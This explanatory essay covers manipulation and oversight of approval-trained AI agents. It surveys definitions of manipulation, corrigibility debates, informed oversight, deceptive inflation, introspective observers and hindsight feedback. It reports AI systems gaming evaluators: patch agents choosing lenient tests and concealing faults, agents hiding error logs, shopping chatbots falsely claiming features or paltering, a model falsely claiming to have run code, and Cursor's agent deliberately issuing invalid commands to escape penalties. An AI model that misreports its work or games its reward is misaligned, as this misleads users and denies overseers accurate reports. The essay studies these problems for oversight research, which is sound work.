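One reader objected that people sometimes have good reason to commit themselves, as when crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann acknowledged that this had merit but still preferred the stricter standard, even though it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. Ammann also says that self-direction isn't a complete account of legitimacy. An agent could leave every choice to the evaluator and still decide which options they see, as the valet can by putting certain photographs at the top of the pile.

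Ammann's standard fits a common view of why manipulation is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself, because manipulated people aren't in control of their own behaviour. If they are right, someone who later endorses the influence might forgive the manipulation, but their endorsement wouldn't make it legitimate.

### Can people object while it is happening?

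In the discussion of *The limits of corrigibility*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a way around the circularity. An AI system is corrigible, roughly, if it helps its user and keeps the user in control. Armstrong worried about an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant conversation. Christiano replied that the pleasantness doesn't matter, and that if someone asked him now whether an AI should secretly try to make him value something, he would say no.

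The user can also ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to make the user believe something, the user can tell it to stop influencing them in ways they don't currently endorse. The AI could then continue only by ignoring a direct instruction or lying, and further questions would probably expose inconsistencies unless it told more and more lies. Christiano hopes that tests like this could separate corrigible systems from those maintaining an elaborate deception, with no ambiguous cases in between. Because the user can object before a manipulation succeeds, these tests don't depend on whether the user endorses it afterward.

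Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he had two doubts. One was that it doesn't help much when the AI has to work out what the user wants. Suppose the billionaire decides to leave his money to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs or appeal to the billionaire's emotions. Either approach would fit the billionaire's existing values, and he has no settled view that would give him a reason to object.

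Armstrong also pointed out that true answers can easily mislead. If asked about its purpose, an AI manipulating the billionaire could say that it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. Our patch-writing agent could similarly say that it was helping the evaluator decide which patches to approve. Armstrong was more hopeful that researchers could find ways to make an AI's answers informative, and Christiano's test would need such answers.

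Wei Dai, another participant, described an AI that answers every question honestly but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It openly offers to discuss whether the user should change a value, and presents its arguments so clearly that they are very convincing. The user could question it at length, find nothing wrong and still adopt a mistaken value. If the AI then defers to the user's current values, nothing leads the user back to the original ones.

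Christiano agreed that the AI should follow the current user, and that the user's values could shift. He wanted the AI to influence people only in the way they want, so that they do no worse than if they had reflected without it. He didn't expect to eliminate moral error. Wei Dai worried that small mistakes about how people want their values to change could accumulate, and that many people have only a vague idea of how they want them to change. The AI's own tendencies would then largely determine where they ended up.

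## Does it matter how the agent persuades and what it aims at?

How an agent persuades matters because it can win the same verdict by informing the evaluator or by bypassing their judgment, and the verdict deserves trust only in the first case. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and an agent trained on approval can manipulate in many ways without obvious signs such as guilt trips or false urgency. It helps more to ask what the agent is aiming at, especially whether it would argue for approval even if the work were bad.

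### What makes influence manipulative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man, Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He might instead charm her, nag her, exaggerate the benefits or make her feel guilty. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

One view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The example that fits it best is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where an unnoticed message makes people buy a Coke. But the target of a guilt trip usually still deliberates, so a strict version of this view misses common kinds of manipulation. A looser version that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking or dressing up for a job interview. The lenient test from the earlier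 sections also fits this view poorly, because it works even on an evaluator who reasons perfectly.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection well, but it doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager hides nothing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know what the estate agent is doing and still be drawn in. Klenk also worries that the definition shifts the burden onto victims, who are expected to get better at spotting manipulation.

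Robert Noggle in 1996 described manipulation as a kind of trickery in which someone tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. False beliefs fall short, and so does attention that dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Iago clearly manipulates Othello in this sense when he gives him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. This account covers more than a truthfulness rule does, because an agent that dwells on a patch's elegant code and hurries past its risks has misdirected the evaluator's attention even if it says nothing false.

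Nagging is a problem for this account too, since it doesn't seem to trick anyone. Noggle has since argued that pressure leads people into a different mistake, acting against their own better judgment. Klenk objects that trickery requires an intention to trick. Software that tests several web designs and automatically keeps the most effective one may end up with a manipulative design that nobody intended. Approval training can produce manipulative answers in much the same way.

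Klenk therefore defines influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method to reveal reasons to the person. Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, though it may leave the person's rationality intact. A recommender system that shows people whatever holds their attention fits Klenk's description, even if no one meant to mislead them.

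This may also be too broad. People dress up for interviews because it works, though an outfit reveals little about how they would do the job. Klenk acknowledges a risk that all generative AI systems would count as manipulative. That risk applies to approval training, which reinforces even an honest explanation because it won approval.

It could help to compare, as Klenk suggests, what the system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An agent with that aim would tell the evaluator about every fault it knew of, so the agent with the lenient test fails the comparison. An honest explanation of a sound patch passes, no matter why training reinforced it. Nobody has to prove what the agent intended. But an honest agent and an opportunist may describe a sound patch in the same words, so the comparison has to include how the agent describes faulty patches.

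Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that makes some influence look manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem.

### Counting manipulative cues

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) defines rational persuasion and manipulation in terms meant to be measurable. Rational persuasion changes or reinforces people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. The researchers admit that the two are hard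 to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* applied this approach to Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
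- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About two-thirds discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, and the rest read one-sided flip cards. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told only one version to use manipulative cues, and told the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after, then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to give up part of a bonus.

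The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. A language model judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the other. Both versions did better than the cards at strengthening people's views and getting them to sign a petition. But the version told to manipulate had no significant advantage over the other, even though it used cues more often.

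Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. If the pattern is causal, training on approval could discourage some kinds of manipulation and strengthen others.

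Results also varied by setting. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. So a low rate of manipulation, or of success, in one setting is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

The study counts an attempt at manipulation as harmful even if it fails. That seems right for deciding what to reward, because a method that fails on a careful evaluator may work on a tired one. But the cues don't cover everything that matters here, since an agent can choose a lenient test and truthfully report "it passed" without using any of them. Klenk also doubts that anyone can recognise manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

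### Should the agent care what the evaluator concludes?

If the problem is that the agent wants a particular verdict, one remedy is an agent that provides relevant information and has no preference about what the evaluator concludes. It would have no reason to choose a lenient test over an informative one. Steven Byrnes considers this idea in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and sees much in its favor, but rejects it.

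Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover important truths about the world and explain them to people. Byrnes argues that nobody can successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. A good teacher notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer explanation, which means planning to change the listener's beliefs. Because what people want depends partly on what they believe, it can also mean changing what they want.

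The best reply is that wanting someone to understand is different from wanting a particular verdict. An agent that wants the evaluator to understand prefers approval for a sound patch and rejection for a faulty one, while an agent that just wants approval wants it in both cases.

The two aims lead to different choices in the patch example. An agent rewarded for approvals would choose the lenient test, which wins twice as many approvals as full disclosure. An agent rewarded for the evaluator's accuracy would disclose everything. Both might work hard on their explanations, and they might describe a sound patch identically, but their accounts of a faulty one would differ.

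This answers Byrnes's objection for questions of fact, since the agent can care a great deal about being understood without favouring approval. But someone still has to decide which facts the evaluator most needs to understand, as with the accuracy test. An agent that wants to be understood might also use bad methods, such as frightening the evaluator into paying attention. On questions of value, there may be no fact that settles which verdict is right.

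One commenter on the post suggests allowing the AI to influence beliefs only in certain ways. For example, if it were helping people write rules for AI behaviour, it could explain the relevant considerations without planning around how people would respond. If it thought they were about to make a mistake, it could leave a note saying so instead of slanting its presentation. The commenter accepts that this would make the AI less useful in some ways. A patch-writing agent could follow the same rule by describing the patch impartially, then openly recommending approval and giving its reasons.

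### Is manipulation a confused idea?

Byrnes also doubts that manipulation has a precise definition. According to Byrnes's post, people intuitively think a person's choices start with their free will, with nothing earlier causing them. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, the act seems to start with Bob's will instead of theirs. On this view, we call someone manipulated when their action starts with another person's will.

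But people's choices have earlier causes, including what others tell them, so they don't really start where the picture says they do. Byrnes expects that the better an AI can predict people, the less sense the line between counsel and manipulation will make to it. Which word we use also depends partly on whether we like the influence. People who are good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership, and Byrnes fears that an AI would excuse itself the same way.

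One commenter replies that deception, at least, doesn't depend on ideas about free will. On this account, a speaker deceives by saying something false or incomplete that predictably gives the listener a false belief, and the listener then acts in a way that serves the speaker's preferences. Byrnes maintains that ideas about free will affect how people think about such cases, but accepts that a muddled everyday concept can overlap with a well-defined one.

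Another commenter argued that a precise concept probably exists, because a general intelligence has to divide its goals into subgoals. If the parts working on different subgoals manipulated one another, the whole system would stop working, so any such system must have a way to prevent this. The commenter admitted that we can't tell from this argument what the concept is. Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts.

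The first commenter's description is enough for patches. The evaluator wants working software throughout, and we can ask what they believe and what the agent knew without settling questions about free will. Byrnes's doubts matter more when an AI changes what people want. Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI whose motivations loosely resemble human ones, and offers no view on language models.

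### Would the agent be comfortable revealing its methods?

Developers have to write rules for their models before philosophers agree on a definition of manipulation. A simple rule of thumb, the disclosure test, is that the agent should be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

The values that developers publish can support such a test. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its guidance for models around five values, two of which bear directly on persuasion. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model does, what it knows and what it is uncertain about. The other is supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose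 and act for themselves. A model that followed both would presumably give a true account of how it was trying to persuade someone.

The disclosure test works best against influence that depends on secrecy. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues talked users out of booking, and it could hardly have told them why. But the lenient test works even on an evaluator who knows how the agent chose it, so the agent could announce its whole strategy without losing approvals. It would lose them only by revealing which of the passing patches were faulty. The disclosure test therefore has to cover what the agent leaves out as well as how it persuades.

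Open pressure, such as nagging, can also pass the test. An agent may also be comfortable with methods it shouldn't use. In most of the hidden reasoning that Williams and colleagues examined, the model presented harmful answers as good advice, and a model that reasons this way would have no reason to be uncomfortable.

Two commenters on Byrnes's post discussed an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies but is honest about its methods when asked. One thought this gave the user enough control, because the AI would have to admit that it planned to keep emphasising how wonderful ponies are, and the user could tell it to stop. The other replied that the AI could choose methods that sounded harmless when honestly described, or manipulate the user into never asking. An evaluator would therefore be safer relying on an independent record of what the agent did than on the agent's own account. For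 the patches, this could be a log of every test the agent ran, including those it didn't report.

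## What if the evaluator knows less than the agent?

An evaluator with a log of every test can see what the agent did but may not understand what the results mean. When the agent knows more than the evaluator, its explanation may be the evaluator's only way to reach the right verdict, so the evaluator can't refuse to be influenced by it. The evaluator needs informed oversight, which is the ability to find out whatever the agent knows about how good its work is. Researchers have partial methods for this but no reliable one.

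As the patch example showed, an evaluator who ignores everything the agent says rejects sound work. They could instead reject only what they don't understand, but this rule would exclude acts that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. The rule is also hard to apply, since any act may have consequences that nobody has thought of.

The evaluator could also judge each act as if they had thought of it themselves. But people who work out a clever plan usually know why it works. Someone judging an agent's plan lacks that knowledge, and the agent may have chosen the plan because of a flaw the evaluator can't see.

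### Why a smarter evaluator can still fail

Paul Christiano described the problem in 2016. Agent A acts, evaluator B scores the act, and A receives the score as its reward. B can misjudge the act even if it is much more intelligent than A, because A may know something B doesn't. Suppose A's task is to create original art, and it copies an existing picture instead. A knows where the picture came from, but if B has never seen the original, it may not be able to tell that the picture is a copy. B would then reward plagiarism as highly as original work.

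Christiano later gave the example of an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. B might observe every bit the agent sends and still learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence can do great damage. To give the agent a reason not to cause trouble, B must be able to detect any trouble the agent causes deliberately.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a more formal condition. Let U(y) be the true value of an act *y*, and B(y) the evaluator's score. From A's point of view, maximising the score is equivalent to maximising true value if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, the score must be at least as good an estimate as A's own. B may still make mistakes, as long as A can't predict and exploit them. The entry calls the difficulty of meeting this condition a serious obstacle for approval-directed agents,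 which choose the acts their evaluator would rate most highly.

The condition can fail when checking an answer is harder than producing it. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and A finds one but hands over only part of it. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's solutions mostly don't match A's, so B can't tell whether A's part belongs to a full solution. Or suppose B wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain them. B then has to give both kinds the same score.

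A commenter on the entry points out that these cases differ. The Sudoku agent can prove its answer is good by showing the full solution, and is easy to reward for doing so. With the pictures, the agent can prove there is a message by revealing it, but it has no short proof that there isn't one. Patches are often like the pictures, because one failing input proves that a patch is faulty, while passing tests rarely prove that it is sound. The evaluator therefore has to get the agent to volunteer evidence against its own work.

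### Can the evaluator pay for explanations?

Christiano considered making the explanation part of what the agent is rewarded for. The agent would submit an act *a* with an explanation *e* and try to maximise

B(a) + I(e)

where I measures how much the explanation tells the evaluator about the act. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that the two terms conflict whenever an honest explanation lowers the score. The agent will then tend to choose acts that it can explain well but that aren't necessarily good, or acts that look good only while it withholds the explanation.

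Adjusting the size of the bonus may not help. Suppose, for example, that a patch that looks sound earns 10 points, a patch the evaluator knows is faulty earns 2, and revealing a fault the evaluator would have missed earns a bonus of *b*. An agent with a faulty patch gets 10 for keeping quiet and 2 + *b* for revealing the fault, so it reveals the fault only if *b* is more than 8. But then a faulty patch with its fault revealed earns more than a sound patch with nothing surprising to reveal, so the agent would do best by writing faulty patches and revealing their faults.

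Saunders proposes an evaluator that learns from past explanations. It scores each act before reading that act's explanation, but uses what it learned from all earlier ones, and it rewards an explanation only if it contains something new. An agent that finds a deceptive trick does best by using it and then explaining it, because the act and the explanation both score highly. If the agent tries the trick again, the evaluator recognises it and gives little reward for either. The agent also has no reason to save a trick for later, because training treats each act separately.

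The proposal works only if an explanation of one trick helps the evaluator recognise others like it. Saunders acknowledges that training would be harder, since each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. The agent may also be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it well enough, and until then the evaluator couldn't detect the problem. The proposal also rewards every trick the first time, which may be acceptable in a test environment but not when a single bad patch could do serious harm.

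### What training rewards when evaluators see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when evaluators see only some of what happened. In their model, a sequence of events *s* has true value G(s) and produces a log. The evaluator sees the log, forms a belief about the events behind it, and judges the agent by G_obs(s), the value the evaluator expects those events to have. A policy's J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over the sequences it produces. If the same events always produce the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs, whatever its J.

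The evaluator can err in two directions:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is how much they overestimate the events and E⁻ is how much they underestimate them. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy such as the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent increases the average overestimate and looks better as a result (E⁺ and J_obs both rise).
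- Overjustification: the agent reduces the average underestimate but does worse in reality (E⁻ and J both fall).

In their first example, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then tries to install a program called CUDA. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, which adds 10 points, and failure costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but the evaluator would dislike a hidden failure more than an open one, so it costs 6. After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the driver, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Suppose the evaluator considers these two explanations equally likely. They then value such a log at −2, halfway between −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping. The policy of hiding errors therefore has

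J = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0

J_obs = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

Logging errors openly is worth 3.5 and looks like 3.5, so training favours the worse policy, which looks better. This is deceptive inflation. It would stop only if the evaluator thought a log showing no errors had more than a five in six chance of concealing a failure.

The second example shows that an agent can also reveal too much. After installing Python, again worth 1 point, the agent can try to install the NumPy library, with a 50% chance of success. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks as if the agent never tried. The agent can switch on detailed messages, but the evaluator would rather not read them, and they take 1 point off a success. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success.

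| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Installs NumPy with detailed messages | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try to install NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Training now favours the detailed messages even though the quiet installation is better, which is an example of overjustification. With these numbers, no level of trust makes the quiet installation score best. Once the evaluator thinks silence has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, the agent scores best by not trying to install NumPy at all.

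Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it but the student gets less help. An agent could similarly overjustify a one-line patch by running and reporting hundreds of needless tests. Everything in its report would be honest, but the evaluator would have been better off with fewer tests and a shorter report.

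They also prove that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. One can see why from the definitions, which imply that

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

when each term is an average over everything the policy does. The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so the left side is larger. The right side can grow only if overestimates rise or underestimates fall.

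In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact model of what the evaluator believed after seeing each log. The algorithm then found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't infer from the evaluator's choices how they value each case.

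Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average value correctly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic. Their model also leaves out anything the agent tells the evaluator directly, because the log depends only on events. Their results therefore apply to an agent that hides a failed test, but not to one that persuades the evaluator to excuse the failure.

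### What would the evaluator need to know?

Google DeepMind bases part of its plan for advanced AI on informed oversight. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed those outputs. Misalignment here means that the AI knowingly causes harm its developers didn't intend. In one of the plan's hypothetical scenarios, which resembles the patch example, an AI system earns reward when developers deploy its code, so it learns to write mediocre tests that the code easily passes.

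The plan defines "knew" to include any information in the system or its training process that could in principle predict the harm, even if the system can't put it into words. This breadth matters because training can reinforce an act that fools the evaluator even when the agent doesn't recognise that the act has this effect.

DeepMind also has a more modest aim, which it calls amplified oversight. The aim is for a person's feedback on a single output to be as good as if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect. This is close to the informed-judgment standard, and it also leaves open who supplies the missing information. One option is a second AI that looks for flaws. A lawyer can't quickly check a contract of several thousand pages, but can judge a few lines that the second AI has picked out.

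DeepMind concedes in the plan that informed oversight doesn't cover harms the AI doesn't know about. For example, an AI might design a new compound without realising that it has destructive properties, and an overseer who knew everything the AI knew would still approve it. DeepMind classes this as a mistake, which calls for other precautions such as careful testing and gradual deployment. That classification seems right, because if neither the agent nor the evaluator could have known about a fault in a patch, the approval is wrong but the agent hasn't tampered with anything. DeepMind also says it doesn't know whether informed oversight will work in practice.

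Even a fully honest agent may be unable to explain some of its judgments, because they may rest on statistical patterns that have no short description in words. The evaluator would then need another way to learn what the agent knows, a problem Christiano and colleagues named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. A solution would remove much of the difficulty that Lang and colleagues found. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that, in its model, the ambiguity in human feedback disappears if people can translate the AI's internal concepts into their own. It also disappears if people judge only behaviour they correctly understand, provided that behaviour is varied enough.

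Researchers have tried to find this knowledge with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One method, contrast-consistent search, uses no human labels and looks for a feature that is logically consistent, so that if a statement counts as true, its negation counts as false. But as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains, arbitrary features can also meet this requirement. In later tests, the probes picked out the most prominent feature in the data instead of truth. Probes trained on human labels work well on questions people can answer, but nobody knows how far they can be trusted on questions too hard for people, where an evaluator would need them most.

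### Training a model to answer questions about itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more flexible method. The researchers added an "observer" role to the language model Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the usual assistant. The observer is the same network, so it can use the computation behind the assistant's answers, but it receives its own questions and earns reward only for accuracy. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the assistant hadn't run anything.

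The first stage of training used examples of correct answers. In some, the observer saw a user's message and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. In others, the researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the reply alone. In the second stage, the observer could reason before choosing among possible descriptions of the assistant's next reply, or before estimating how likely the assistant was to behave in a certain way if someone edited the prompt. The researchers checked these answers against samples of what the assistant did. Throughout, they used extra training to keep the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

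They then tested the observer on five kinds of problem it hadn't trained on:

- changing an ethical judgment to please the user
- giving a different answer to a harmless science question when the context is dangerous
- cheating on coding tasks
- claiming to be human or to have run code
- letting unrelated values influence numerical estimates

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

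| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a model that interprets internal activity) | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant directly | 0.776 |

Access to the assistant's own computation seems to matter, since two larger models from other families scored only 0.684 and 0.647 when given the observer's training data. The observer's lead over honesty training is less secure, because an extra instruction to be honest raised that method's score to 0.884. The observer also scored lower, at 0.823, when it reasoned and stated a probability. A much larger model that only read the conversation scored about the same (0.822).

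Observer training also made the assistant more open. The score for asking it directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers don't know whether the assistant became better at reporting on itself or its behaviour became easier to read.

These results all come from one model, and the coding test had only 40 cases. The assistant answered without visible reasoning, so the researchers couldn't compare the observer with chain-of-thought monitoring. The tests asked only yes-or-no questions. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the observer's longer answers or try models deliberately trained to have hidden goals. Since the observer learned from behaviour that people or software could check, it may have learned to predict what the assistant does without being able to report everything the assistant knows. An evaluator who asked whether the agent knew of a fault in its patch would be relying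 on the observer's untested ability to report such knowledge.

The researchers also recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The observer and assistant share a network, and training one has been shown to affect the other. An evaluator could still use the reports to decide which patches to examine more closely, while basing the agent's reward on something else.

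## Does it help to give feedback after the consequences are known?

An evaluator who can't find out what the agent knows can sometimes wait to see how its advice turns out before judging it. This hindsight feedback helps most when the consequences appear soon and the evaluator recognises them. In experiments with shopping assistants, it produced far better advice than ratings given at the end of the conversation. However, an agent can learn to dodge the outcomes that would count against it.

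### Why false hopes stop paying

People who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are largely rating a forecast. A customer who has just chosen a television is pleased because they expect it to suit them, and the shop's chatbot can raise that expectation without finding them a better television. *RLHS*, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, expresses the difference with two values:

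Foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here *s* is the state of the world (such as which televisions have which features), *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and θ stands for the user's preferences. EU is the total benefit the user can expect over some later period if the world is in state *s* and they act on *z*. The two values differ only in where *s* comes from. It comes from the user's beliefs, *b*, in the foresight value, which depend on what the chatbot told them, and from *w*, the information held by a separate world model (a system that predicts what will happen), in the hindsight value.

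Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and values a television at 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. One television has a 25% chance of being 8K, but the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With hindsight feedback, the chatbot's words still affect its score by influencing what the customer buys, but they raise the score only if they lead to a better purchase.

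Developers can use a language model as a world model to simulate the outcome of a purchase instead of waiting for a real one. If they leave the conversation out of its prompt, the agent's false claim about resolution can't change the simulated television. The world model may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the agent said, so the agent gains nothing by trying to distort its predictions. The agent could still exploit an existing error. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that one brand's televisions have 8K resolution, training will favour recommending that brand.

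### Televisions, restaurants and courses

*RLHS* tested the idea on two assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, that recommended products, restaurants or online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. In each conversation, the customer could choose one of three options or none, and only the assistant could see the options' features. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 pairs of conversations, each labeled with the conversation the evaluator preferred.

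They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an option that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television. Two sets had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the description of a third, at $1,010, didn't give its resolution. Buying the $1,438 set would score 1, and buying the $1,860 set would score about 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate feedback said that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 set.

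As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell in all three tasks. These are the final shopping results for Llama-2-7B under one of the training algorithms, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
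| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first assistant would have done better to buy nothing. Feedback given in hindsight made the advice worth having, though 0.18 is far from the best possible score. The last row suggests that a fairly weak world model is enough, at least when it only has to predict whether a product has a feature.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined the effects of immediate feedback more closely. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a feature, it claimed the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. Its own estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims. Training also made paltering, or misleading with true statements, more harmful to customers. Paltering was associated with a drop in utility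 of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, when the drop was larger than for any other kind of misleading talk the paper tracked. Hindsight feedback has an advantage over a truthfulness rule here, because a bad purchase counts against the agent whether a lie or a true statement led to it.

### What people said once they knew

*RLHS* also includes an experiment in which 200 people used a chatbot to shop for an item with a required feature. Half used a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

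| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the better assistant. The purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' answers were generated in advance, and there were only ten shopping scenarios. But the participants were real people, which makes it less likely that the main result depends on a quirk of the simulated customer.

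Most of these experiments used *partial hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns only about the option the customer chose and so can miss false claims about the others. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal the overpayment. With full hindsight, which *RLHS* calls "oracle" hindsight, the evaluator learns about every option and can detect the overpayment. Outside a simulation, though, people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

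### Learning from what real users do next

After withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. Immediate reactions are much easier to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly on the heart emojis that users gave its messages. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, but pushing this reward too far led the model to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to keep using the assistant, and they warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model.

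Software offers a quicker test, since programmers soon keep or discard an edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on what users do after it responds. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. This is encouraging for hindsight feedback, but the agent also found ways to avoid bad outcomes without doing better work. The developers had been discarding any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers changed the reward after both problems were found.

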